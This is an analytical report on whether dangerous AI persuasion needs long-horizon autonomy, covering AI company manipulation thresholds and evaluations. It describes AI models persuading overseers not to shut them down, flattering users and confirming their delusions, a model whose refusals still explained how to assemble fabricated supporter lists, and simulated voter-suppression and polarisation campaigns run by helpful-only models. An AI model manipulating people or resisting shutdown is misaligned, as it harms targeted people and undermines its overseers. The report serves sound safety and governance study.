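# Routes to dangerous AI influence that do not need long-horizon autonomy

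## The claim that dangerous AI persuasion must wait for autonomy

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do through communication. Most of these systems are chatbots, which run on language models. These are programs that have learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Persuasion can be fair, as when a chatbot gives a smoker sound reasons to quit. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses such as loneliness or fear.

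Worries about AI persuasion range from fraud and election interference to the possibility that an AI system could talk people into handing it power. People disagree more about when these worries become urgent, and some argue that persuasion becomes dangerous only once AI can also carry out long tasks by itself, such as planning and running a campaign. If they are right, an AI company can tie its warning threshold for persuasion to its threshold for autonomy. A threshold here is a level of capability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or reassess a model. This report calls that view, together with its implication for thresholds, the coupling claim. Some AI companies have built a version of it into their safety policies.

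### Agents, autonomy and time horizons

On its own, a language model answers when someone writes to it and then stops. An AI agent is a language model plus software that gives it tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and feeds the result of each action back into it, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and a long time with little human help. Booking a flight takes hardly any, but running a charity's fundraising for six months, noticing which appeals had failed and writing better ones would take a lot.

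Researchers often track this ability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation nonprofit METR updates as it tests new models, explains the method. METR pays specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has the form

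P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

so a task exactly as long as the horizon comes out at one half.

Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its page in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially; on METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months.

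A 16-hour horizon describes how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The figure also applies only loosely to persuasion. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, whereas much real work involves other people and has no automatic score. In earlier research, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Persuading someone seems closer to those judgement tasks than to fixing a bug.

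The absolute time horizons are also fairly uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a company promised to act at a measured horizon of 40 hours, the true horizon at that point might be 17 hours, or 92.

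### The argument and the best case for it

Laid out in steps, the reasoning behind the coupling claim is roughly this:

1. Serious influence takes a sustained campaign.
2. A sustained campaign needs planning, delivery, memory of what has happened so far, and adaptation to how the target responds.
3. An AI can supply these things only if it has long-horizon autonomy.
4. So an AI that is persuasive and nothing more is not yet dangerous.

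Even if all three premises are true, a persuasive model could still be dangerous, because people or ordinary software might supply whatever it lacks. The argument also needs the premise that the AI has to do the whole job itself, and much of the disagreement is about that premise.

The claim has considerable merit, partly because a single conversation usually changes little. A person who has held a political view for twenty years has heard most of the opposing arguments, and their friends, habits and newspapers keep reminding them of the answers. A chatbot might get that person to concede a point one evening, but the next day they return to the same friends and newspapers without the chatbot there to respond. To make the change last, someone has to come back, find out which doubts have come up since, and address them.

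Major decisions are hard to influence for a different reason. Sending one's savings to a stranger, leaving a marriage or joining an armed group takes time and several separate steps, and at each step a bank clerk or a sister may ask what is going on. A persuader who appears only once can't respond to those questions. Human professionals seem to know this. Recruiters for intelligence services cultivate a source over months, and advertisers pay to repeat their messages.

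This kind of work also looks like a long task in METR's sense. METR describes the typical multi-hour task as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before. Persuading a reluctant person is similar, because each answer brings out the next objection, and a persuader who has forgotten earlier conversations will repeat mistakes. If that is right, an AI that does badly at long tasks should also do badly at persuasion campaigns, and measuring its ability at long tasks should give some warning of its ability to run campaigns.

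A defender of the claim can reply that people have always been able to run influence campaigns, and that as long as people must plan and supervise each one, the number of capable staff limits the damage. On this view, AI that only reduces the work of writing is a nuisance, and the real change comes when the staff are no longer needed. This is probably the best answer to the missing premise, but whether it works depends on how much of the work in a campaign was writing and talking to begin with, and talking is most of the work in a fraud where each victim needs hours of daily chat.

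Another argument for the claim is based on timing. One reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an online essay about how AI might win people over, guessed that AI would surpass humans at mathematics and programming long before it did so at persuasion. The reader reasoned that evolution had strongly favored persuasive skill in humans, and that feedback for training a machine to persuade is slow, since a change of mind may take months to show, whereas software can check a proof immediately. If the reader is right about the order, AI would cross a threshold on autonomy before it surpassed humans at persuasion, even though persuasion doesn't logically depend on autonomy. But the reader had doubts about the guess, because language models were already writing good legal arguments and effective comments in online debates.

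All of this is strongest for a single target who starts out opposed. The premise that serious influence takes a campaign gets weaker as the audience grows, because a conversation that rarely changes a settled view might still do so one time in a hundred. If a chatbot talked once to each of two million voters and moved 1% of them, it would have moved 20,000, enough to decide a close election, without running a campaign on any one voter. Experiments are needed to find out what short conversations achieve, but a time horizon would miss this case. METR treats solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so two million ten-minute conversations would be a ten-minute task.

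The premise is also weaker when the target has unusual power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that persuasion good enough to win over the leader of an AI company would open far subtler routes to AI control than mass manipulation, and that such leaders may be easier to win over than most people because they already expect AI to turn out well. This is conjecture about a handful of people, but it suggests that "serious influence" need not mean influencing many people. However, winning over an executive might take months, in which case the AI would still need to run a campaign.

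### Three readings

People who accept the coupling claim may be accepting quite different things.

- The lone-AI reading: an AI acting alone needs long-horizon autonomy to run an influence campaign.
- The general reading: any dangerous influence that involves AI needs an AI with long-horizon autonomy.
- The policy reading: a company may therefore leave persuasion unmeasured until its models' autonomy is high.

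If the claim is about an AI running a persuasion campaign alone, it is close to true by definition. Running a campaign alone means pursuing a goal over many steps and a long time without help, which is long-horizon autonomy. How much autonomy a short campaign needs is debatable, but a clear counterexample is hard to imagine.

The general reading is a much stronger claim, and one clear counterexample would refute it. Suppose that ten people in an office choose the targets, write the schedule and keep the records, while a chatbot with almost no autonomy writes every message. If the operation does serious damage, the general reading is false, because the AI involved had no long-horizon autonomy. The lone-AI reading is unaffected, because no AI acted alone. People can therefore disagree about whether the same incident counts against the coupling claim when one person is defending the lone-AI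 reading, which is close to a truism, and another is attacking the general reading, which is a forecast about the world.

The policy reading is advice, and it can fail in more ways than the general reading. It fails if the general reading is false, at least where the damage is the kind the company set out to prevent. It can also fail when the general reading is true, because a company can judge autonomy only by testing, and a test built from software tasks might give a low score to a model that is already good at handling people over several weeks. The advice could still be harmless in practice if models always happened to cross the autonomy threshold before their persuasion became dangerous. The recent pace of progress makes this more plausible than it sounds. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in a little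 over thirteen months. A company that waits for high autonomy may therefore not wait long, but any damage done by less autonomous models in the meantime would have gone unmeasured.

### Whose aims, what harm, and how to judge a case

In the office example, the aims belonged to people. AI safety researchers call this misuse, as when someone uses a model to defraud people, recruit them or sway their votes. They distinguish it from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims of its own that its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might, for example, try to persuade its overseers not to shut it down. Some cases fit neither description well. A company might train a chatbot to keep users talking, and the chatbot might come to flatter them and confirm their delusions, even though no person or model set out to change their beliefs.

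The coupling claim is far more plausible for misalignment than for misuse. A model with aims of its own has no people working for it, at least at first, so it needs another source of planning and memory. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it judged that it had a realistic chance of success. It then examines what would have to be true first, beginning with the properties that make a system capable of trying. A chatbot that answers one message and stops is a poor candidate for such an attempt, but a swindler can use it even if it lacks those properties.

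The harms also differ in severity. Persuasion can lead one person to lose their savings or their life, or it can change the result of an election. At the extreme, people could permanently lose control of AI systems. Someone who calls only this last harm "dangerous" makes the general reading nearly the same as the lone-AI reading, and harm to individuals, however many, no longer counts as evidence against the claim. That is a legitimate use of the word, as long as the person doesn't conclude that a company can ignore persuasion that causes the other harms.

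Judging a real case requires separating the campaign into its functions. There are five, the four components in the argument plus the goal, and something other than an autonomous AI can fill each of them.

| Function | What it involves | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deciding what the target should come to believe or do | A person, a government, a company's commercial interest |
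| Plan | Choosing targets, order and timing | Staff, a written playbook |
| Delivery | Writing the messages and holding the conversations | Hired writers, a chatbot that answers one message at a time, a news feed |
| Memory | Keeping track of what the target has said and done | Staff notes, a customer database, a product's stored memory |
| Adaptation | Changing the approach when it isn't working | Staff who read the results, software that tests rival messages, retraining |

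The memory row covers one kind of continuity, meaning anything that carries influence from one contact to the next. Staff notes and stored memory provide continuity, and so does a user's habit of coming back every evening, which requires no effort from the persuader.

The test for any case has three parts:

- Who or what supplied the goal, the plan, the delivery, the memory and the adaptation?
- How severe was the harm?
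- Would a threshold on autonomy have flagged it?

The last part needs some care now that the best models can carry out long tasks autonomously. If criminals use such a model only to translate their messages, the model might well have crossed an autonomy threshold before the crime, but this would be a coincidence, because the crime would have gone the same way with a weaker model. The answer should depend on whether the operation used the model's autonomy, not on whether the model had any. Severity is the hardest part to settle, because a large operation with thousands of posts may have persuaded almost nobody, and such a case is only weak evidence against the coupling claim.

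### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

The idea that AI persuasion could do great damage without any agent behind it is older than today's chatbots. Daniel Kokotajlo described it in *Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?* (2020), which he wrote while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Kokotajlo marked the whole essay as speculation, and it is best read as a description of a mechanism to look out for.

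Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* lists six kinds of tool, none of which needs to form its own plan and carry it out over months. Analyzers work out which messages succeed with which groups, as political campaigns already do with focus groups and test advertisements. Feeders choose what people see, as search engines and social media feeds do. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while coaches read the conversation and advise a human persuader on what to say next. The remaining two are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that would make another AI system agree to a request.

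Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect such tools to improve before AGI arrives. Some persuasive strategies work only after a great deal of trial and error on similar people. No human persuader has time for this, but software with access to millions of conversations could find such strategies. The essay illustrates this with invented numbers. A tool might have learned that a certain challenge flusters 90% of people in some group, and that if the persuader then sympathises and changes the subject, half of those people will go along with a related argument a week later, compared with 10% normally. That would raise the success rate from 10% to 45%. This small campaign needs a plan connecting two contacts a week apart, but the plan comes from a database and a person could carry it out, so the example is a fair illustration of how the premise about autonomy could fail.

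Kokotajlo thinks small gains would matter too, and calls it a big deal if an analyzer makes a group's messages replicate 10% more. This is because gains can compound. If the advantage held through 25 rounds of sharing, a message would end up nearly eleven times as common as a rival that started level with it. The advantage might not hold, though, since rivals copy what works and audiences get bored.

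Kokotajlo then extended the argument to whole societies. Ideologies, including political and religious movements, would use persuasion tools to keep members loyal and win converts. The biggest movements would have the most money and data, so they would build better tools, which would improve with use and make those movements bigger still. Kokotajlo expected this to leave fewer, more powerful ideologies with fewer internal splits. Collective reasoning would get worse, so societies would be slower to notice and fix their problems, including dangerous AI. Kokotajlo also thought war, revolution and terrorism would become more likely.

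Kokotajlo predicted gradual progress, with defences improving alongside, and a real but not massive deterioration in public reasoning. He gave 5% credence to the idea that persuasion tools might be a more important problem than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The historical support is thin. It consists largely of suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century, plus Kokotajlo's impression that public reasoning had got worse over the previous decade.

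One objection in the comments was that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to give up, which would still make debate and coordination harder. Kokotajlo accepted this and said that the emphasis on numbers had perhaps been wrong. Another reader doubted that the problem was about AI at all. This reader argued that any change in technology alters which values spread most easily, but the values that succeed afterward will probably resemble those that succeeded before. Nobody, the reader added, is going to persuade humanity to devote itself to something as odd as making paperclips. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips and agreed that the subject was really the competition between ideas, but thought the resemblance might not hold if technology changes conditions faster than ideas can adapt.

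The third objection bears most directly on the coupling claim. A reader asked why the essay spoke of AI takeover when it described tools that help some people gain power over others, and why an AI without goals would want to take over anything. Kokotajlo replied that, in retrospect, the phrase about takeover without AGI or agency was a mistake, but still thought that an ideology which used AI to entrench itself and then conquered the world could count as a peculiar kind of AI takeover. Kokotajlo sketched an admittedly unrealistic version in which people use a persuasion tool on themselves as a joke, come to believe in its absurd goal, and keep using it to preserve their faith. The humans in that story do the planning and strategic thinking, and the AI only keeps them convinced.

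Applying the test to Kokotajlo's scenario shows that a movement's members supply the goal and the plan, feeds and chatbots handle delivery, stored data serves as memory, and constant retraining on the results provides adaptation. An autonomy threshold would not detect any of this. If something like it happened and did harm on the scale Kokotajlo feared, the general reading would be false and the policy reading would be bad advice. The lone-AI reading would be unaffected, which is roughly what the objection about the title had pointed out.

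## How AI companies tie manipulation thresholds to autonomy, and what their tests show

Three of the largest AI developers have at some point covered manipulation or persuasion in their safety policies, but they disagree about whether autonomy belongs in the definition. A model reaches Anthropic's top threshold only if it runs a campaign almost alone. Google asks whether a model can change what people believe and do, even if it can do little by itself. OpenAI graded its models on persuasion until 2025.

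### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic has two sets of thresholds. The older set is in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with the most extreme risks. Anthropic lists that policy's thresholds as chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Manipulation is instead covered in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, a California transparency law that took effect in January 2026. Manipulation was added to the framework later; the risks Anthropic named when it announced the framework in December 2025 were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

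Anthropic set out its two tiers for manipulation in September 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is the document a company publishes alongside a model to report how it tested it.) A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 is much more demanding. The model must be able to:

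- run deceptive influence operations from end to end, with systematic targeting
- do so with less than 10% human oversight
- build relationships and exploit trust autonomously
- manipulate beliefs over the long term without the target noticing.

To reach Tier 2, a model has to handle four of the five functions in a campaign, which are planning, delivery, memory and adaptation, while people set only the goal. It also has to be good at winning people over. Tier 2 therefore expresses the coupling claim as a threshold. A model that could win a stranger's trust over three months, but needed staff to open the accounts and pick the targets, would not meet Tier 2, however much damage the staff did with it.

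There is a decent argument for drawing a line at 10%. Anthropic doesn't specify what the 10% is a share of, but suppose it means the share h of a campaign's usual staff time that people still have to put in. The staff of one campaign could then run 1/h campaigns: 2.5 at 40%, ten at 10%, and a hundred at 1%. If the number of capable staff limits the damage, as a defender of the coupling claim would say, the risk climbs steeply just where Anthropic has put its line.

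The total effect also depends on how persuasive each campaign is. If each one persuades p times as many people as a campaign written by humans, the total effect grows roughly as p/h. Using invented numbers, a model at 40% oversight whose campaigns persuade five times as many people has a total effect of 5/0.4, or 12.5. A model at 10% oversight that persuades no better than human writers has a total effect of 1/0.1, or 10. The first model would do more harm, but Tier 2 would exclude it because of its oversight level alone.

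### Google's threshold has no autonomy condition

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its safety policy, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A critical capability level is a level at which a model, without safeguards, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

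The current version, 3.1, keeps the definition almost unchanged. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with people, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Neither version requires any autonomy. A chatbot that only responds to messages could reach the level if enough people wrote to it about high-stakes matters.

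Google classes its manipulation threshold as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so it assumes that a person supplies the aim. The misalignment part of its framework has a separate threshold for abilities closer to autonomy, such as getting around basic oversight. Autonomy may still affect how a model is judged for manipulation, because Google expects any risk assessment to consider general abilities such as agency and tool use. It would be one of several things that make a manipulative model more harmful, and a model could reach the manipulation threshold without it.

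Google measures the "additional" harm in its definition against a world without generative AI. If it used the previous month's models as the baseline, each new model would add only a little harm, and none might ever reach the threshold. Google compares the model with rivals later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the fact that similar models are already public may then count in the model's favour.

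The definition has its own gaps. It refers to interactions with the model, which fits a chatbot talking to a voter but fits less well when staff ask a model for two hundred posts and publish them under invented names. People who read those posts interact with the model only in a stretched sense, if at all. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 introduced a lower grade of threshold, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe, but Google applied it to weapons and to misalignment and AI research, not to manipulation.

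For models that reach the level, Google recommends fairly light protection against theft because it thinks harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than other kinds and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI went further, and its position seems to rest partly on the same reasoning.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, in December 2023. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Each category had its own scale, so OpenAI could have given a model the top grade for persuasion and the bottom grade for autonomy.

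That arrangement ended in April 2025, when OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for the risks the company would track. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on the list but removed persuasion. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the document describing how its models should behave), through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse, including influence operations. It also moved long-range autonomy to a research category, for areas that could pose severe risks but didn't yet meet the criteria.

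OpenAI tracked neither persuasion nor autonomy for the time being, so it did not make tracking persuasion depend on autonomy. It didn't specify in the announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails, but we can reconstruct a reasonable case.

The difficulty of measurement is probably the strongest argument against a manipulation threshold. Whether a message changes someone's mind depends on the person, the subject and what they hear the following week, and a laboratory can reproduce only some of that. A threshold that nobody can measure may be worse than none, since it gives an impression of control. The "net new" criterion is also harder for persuasion to meet than for a model that designs a new pathogen, because states and swindlers have long manipulated people without AI. Influence also tends to work slowly, which gives investigators time to find and close a campaign's accounts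 while it is running, whereas nobody can recall a released virus.

These points can be answered. Propaganda is an old problem, but so is computer crime, and OpenAI kept cybersecurity on the list. The lower of its two levels, "High", covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, which is roughly what critics of the removal fear from persuasion. The criterion is "instantaneous or irremediable", so slow influence can meet it, because some of its results are irremediable. A person who has died can't be compensated, and a country can't easily rerun an election after finding out months later that a fake campaign depressed turnout.

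OpenAI returned to manipulation in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The other three risks are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and each has three tiers with descriptions and examples. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and states only briefly that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than tests before it.

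OpenAI's argument for monitoring has merit. The same request for ten friendly messages about a candidate might come from a volunteer or from a foreign intelligence service, and no one can tell which by testing the model. Investigators have a much better chance of telling them apart if they can see that forty accounts opened in the same week all ask for messages about the same candidate. Monitoring may well be a company's most useful safeguard against operations planned by people.

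Monitoring for misuse works only after release, though, and only where the company can see what users do. OpenAI's investigators can see a request for messages but not how the messages affect readers, so they may shut down an operation without learning whether it worked. Monitoring also looks for users with bad intentions. If a new version of a model were much more persuasive than the last, it could influence everyone who asked it for advice, and there would be no suspicious accounts to find. A test before release could at least detect the change. The two methods can be combined, and OpenAI uses both to guard against cyberattacks.

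The framework's definition of severe harm may also make manipulation easy to overlook. The definition covers any foreseeable risk of severe harm, but its example, which follows the Californian law, is a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Damage from manipulation is usually spread out. If 40,000 people each lost $30,000 to similar frauds, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the frauds might not count as a single incident.

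OpenAI therefore has tiers for how autonomous its models are, under the heading of loss of control, but none for how well they manipulate people. Under the policy reading of the coupling claim, this is the right approach, although OpenAI chose it for different reasons.

### Anthropic's simulated influence campaign

Anthropic is the only one of the three to have published scores for a complete influence campaign run by a model. The test first appeared in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outline of the method, it was meant to cover the whole execution of a campaign against platforms' defences, and not just the writing of content. Anthropic rebuilt it in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the new version, which works like this:

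1. Anthropic takes a helpful-only version of the model, one with reduced safety training. The finished model refuses the task, so testing it would show only that it refuses.
2. The model gets access to several mock social media platforms, with tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking how posts perform. To create an account it first has to find a phone number and an email address. It can read the replies to its posts.
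3. It receives one of two assignments. In the voter suppression scenario it must lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots movement. In the polarisation scenario it must find the fault lines between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture.
4. It runs a campaign of several weeks while the mock platforms ban accounts and limit its activity. In some runs the operator sends a new instruction partway through that changes the objective.
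5. Anthropic scores the run against a rubric worth 32 points.

Each scenario comes in three sizes, which differ in the number of fake personas, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. The model attempts each size eight times, for a total of 48 runs across the two scenarios. Anthropic publishes the median score of the eight runs at the largest size, so 16 of the 48 runs determine the two published figures. The median is a fair summary of the model's usual performance, but an operator who could start eight campaigns and fund the most successful one would care more about the best run, which Anthropic does not report.

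The rubric scores how well the model executes the campaign, which takes planning, record-keeping and recovery from setbacks. This makes it much closer to a test of long-horizon autonomy than a test of persuasion. The simulated users reply, and a good operator will adjust to their replies, but a model that wrote very persuasive messages and kept losing its accounts would probably score badly. Because the rubric combines all of this into one number, a low score doesn't show which part of the work the model failed at or whether a person could easily have done that part.

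Anthropic says its test is meant to find out whether a model could meaningfully help a malicious actor by carrying out an operation autonomously. But a less autonomous model could help just as much if the actor had staff. For other risks, Anthropic also runs uplift trials, which test how much a model helps the people using it. A similar trial here would give the mock platforms to two small teams, one with the model and one without, and compare their campaigns. This would measure how much the model helps when people do the planning, which the current test doesn't cover because the only person involved is an operator who may change the objective.

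### The scores through 2026

Under the original method, Mythos Preview met 59.5% and 42.1% of the criteria in April, and Anthropic judged that the model would need substantial human direction to run a real operation. These percentages can't be compared with later scores because Anthropic changed the test in July. It strengthened the simulated defences, changed what the difficulty levels varied and rewrote the rubric, so a later model with a higher percentage might have faced a harder test or a more lenient one. Anthropic also raised the number of runs from three to eight.

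Anthropic rescored three earlier models with the new method, which allows a fair comparison of five models. The figures below are medians out of 32.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 29.5 | 28.5 |

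In July Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation and would need substantial human direction for many of the steps. Two months later it reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with Tier 2. The two models' scores on the polarisation scenario differ by only two and a half points.

So small a gap is hard to interpret. The last few points on the rubric may separate a competent assistant from an independent operator, or Anthropic may have given more weight to voter suppression, where the difference was six points. Outsiders can't check, because the company published no cut-off score with either result. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, has a similar complaint about Anthropic's second threshold for biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed that the next model,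 Mythos 5.2, had not crossed that threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have.

Scores also jumped from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, by 5.5 points on one scenario and 5 on the other, though the models' names suggest a minor update. A threshold that depends on autonomy can go from far off to possibly crossed within one release, which leaves little time to build a persuasion test that doesn't yet exist.

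### An inconclusive verdict

Anthropic classified Tier 2 as inconclusive for Mythos 5.1 and gave two reasons. The test seemed to be saturated, meaning the model scored at or near the maximum the simulation could measure, and Claude models had played the targets. Part of the Tier 2 definition concerns effects on a person, such as whether they come to trust the model and whether a changed belief lasts, and tests on simulated users can't establish those effects.

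Both reasons are sound, though limited. A simulated voter played by another copy of Claude may be far easier to persuade than a real person, or perhaps harder. A score of 29.5 out of 32 shows that a model can use the tools, but not that its efforts would lead anyone to stay home on election day.

However, saturation gives little reassurance. A model slightly below Tier 2 would be expected to score near the ceiling, and so would one far above it. The test can therefore no longer rule out that a model has reached Tier 2, which leaves the question of what to do under that uncertainty.

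Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it treats models as having passed it and applies the matching protections. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it, too, in some cases counts a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out the possibility. If Anthropic applied that rule to manipulation, it would treat Mythos 5.1 as a Tier 2 model until someone showed otherwise. Instead, the company left the classification open and said it would keep strengthening its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test.

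The difference is defensible. A mistake about a weapon could kill a great many people at once, so more caution makes sense there, and a company that treated every saturated test as a crossed threshold would soon be restricting models on very little evidence. But if Tier 2 depends partly on what happens to real people, no score against simulated targets can show that a model has reached it, so the test can only return "not reached" or "inconclusive".

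Anthropic's remaining protection is that the finished models, which have had safety training, refused both scenarios. That is reassuring if someone openly asks Claude to run a voter suppression campaign. The company's election tests suggest that it is harder to stop someone who has already planned the campaign and asks for small parts of it. Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.67% of single harmful requests about elections when tested without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to a model). In longer conversations, where a simulated user pressed for more at each turn, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one of these conversations, the user kept asking for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model declined each time, but its refusals described how to put such a list together.

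### Google DeepMind's experiments on people

Replacing the simulated targets with people is difficult because it would be unethical to test a voter suppression campaign on real voters, but Google DeepMind has shown that much can still be studied with volunteers. Its researchers ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, money or health with a model. Participants in the financial studies made simulated investment decisions, and in the health studies the researchers tracked which dietary supplements participants preferred.

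The researchers measured efficacy (whether the model changes what people believe or do) separately from propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics). They recorded propensity both when they had told the model to manipulate and when they hadn't, and it used such tactics most when told to. The model was able to change beliefs and behaviour in the experiments, but the results differed between topics and between countries. It had least success with health, so testing it only on supplements would have underestimated what it could do with investments.

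How often a model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) did not reliably predict how much it influenced people (its efficacy). A conversation full of pressure and false urgency might fail where a milder one succeeds. Companies can have a program count manipulative tactics in transcripts for much less money than it takes to recruit thousands of people, but the count does not measure how much influence the model had. Similarly, safety training that makes a model use fewer of these tactics is good in itself but may not make the model less persuasive.

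In these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal and arranged the contact, and the participants had agreed to take part. The model only had to talk, so the studies measured persuasion with almost no autonomy involved. They found effects, which is a problem for any policy that would leave persuasion unmeasured until autonomy is high. The studies are weaker evidence about serious harm, because people moving imaginary money have less reason to be careful than people moving their savings.

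The p/h calculation needs both companies' results. Anthropic's test, which had a capable operator but no real audience, gives some evidence about h, and Google DeepMind's studies, which had a real audience but no operation, give some evidence about p.

### A model that needs 40% human oversight

Suppose a model can run most of an influence campaign but needs people for 40% of the work. It would fall far short of Tier 2. Would it go unnoticed?

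A model that does 60% of the work in a campaign has probably automated more than half of the infrastructure steps, which would put it in Tier 1. But this depends more on which work the model does than on the remaining 40%, because the tiers count different things. Infrastructure presumably means tasks such as scheduling and setting up accounts and phone numbers, and a campaign also needs someone to talk to the targets. A model that did all of the talking and a third of the infrastructure might well do 60% of the total work and still miss Tier 1.

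In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines both tiers but gives a verdict only on Tier 2. Its July verdict on Opus 5 concerned whether the model could run an operation autonomously. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction, which leaves open how dangerous it would be when used by people who can provide that direction. Every existing influence operation has such people.

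The three designs come apart more clearly with a few invented models. The table shows how each company's published thresholds would probably treat them.

| Model | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does 60% of a campaign, mostly accounts and scheduling; persuades about as well as a hired writer | Tier 1 | Probably below the level | No tier |
| Talks people round extremely well; can't open an account or keep a schedule | Neither tier | Reaches the level, if enough people use it for important decisions | No tier |
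| Runs whole campaigns alone; persuades hardly anyone | Tier 1 | Below the level | No manipulation tier, though it may count towards loss of control |
| Runs whole campaigns alone and builds trust over months | Tier 2 | Reaches the level | As above |

The second row, a model that is very persuasive but poor at long tasks, tests the coupling claim. Anthropic's thresholds don't cover such a model at all, although a fraud ring with a few dozen staff could do a lot with it. The largest general models are unlikely to fit this description, since the strongest now score well on long tasks. A small, cheap model trained on a million sales conversations might fit it, and a company that decides what to test by looking at autonomy would have no particular reason to examine that model.

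The cyberattack tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* would fill much of the gap if they were adapted to manipulation. The middle tier covers models that give small organisations a substantial boost by removing the bottlenecks that keep them from growing, and the top tier covers models that can attack well-defended targets without human help. A manipulation policy on the same pattern would have a middle tier for a model that lets ten people do the work of a hundred, whichever part of the work the model takes over. A company would test for this by giving the model to people and seeing what they achieve, as in an uplift trial. Autonomy would still matter at the top tier, where Anthropic has put it, but companies would no longer have to wait for it before taking a persuasive model seriously.

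## Covert influence operations planned by people and written with AI

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such operations, and so do companies that sell the service. The people in charge already have a goal, a budget and a way of keeping records, so they can give a chatbot whichever part of the work they find slow or difficult. Influence operations therefore directly test the general reading of the coupling claim, that any dangerous influence involving AI needs an AI with long-horizon autonomy.

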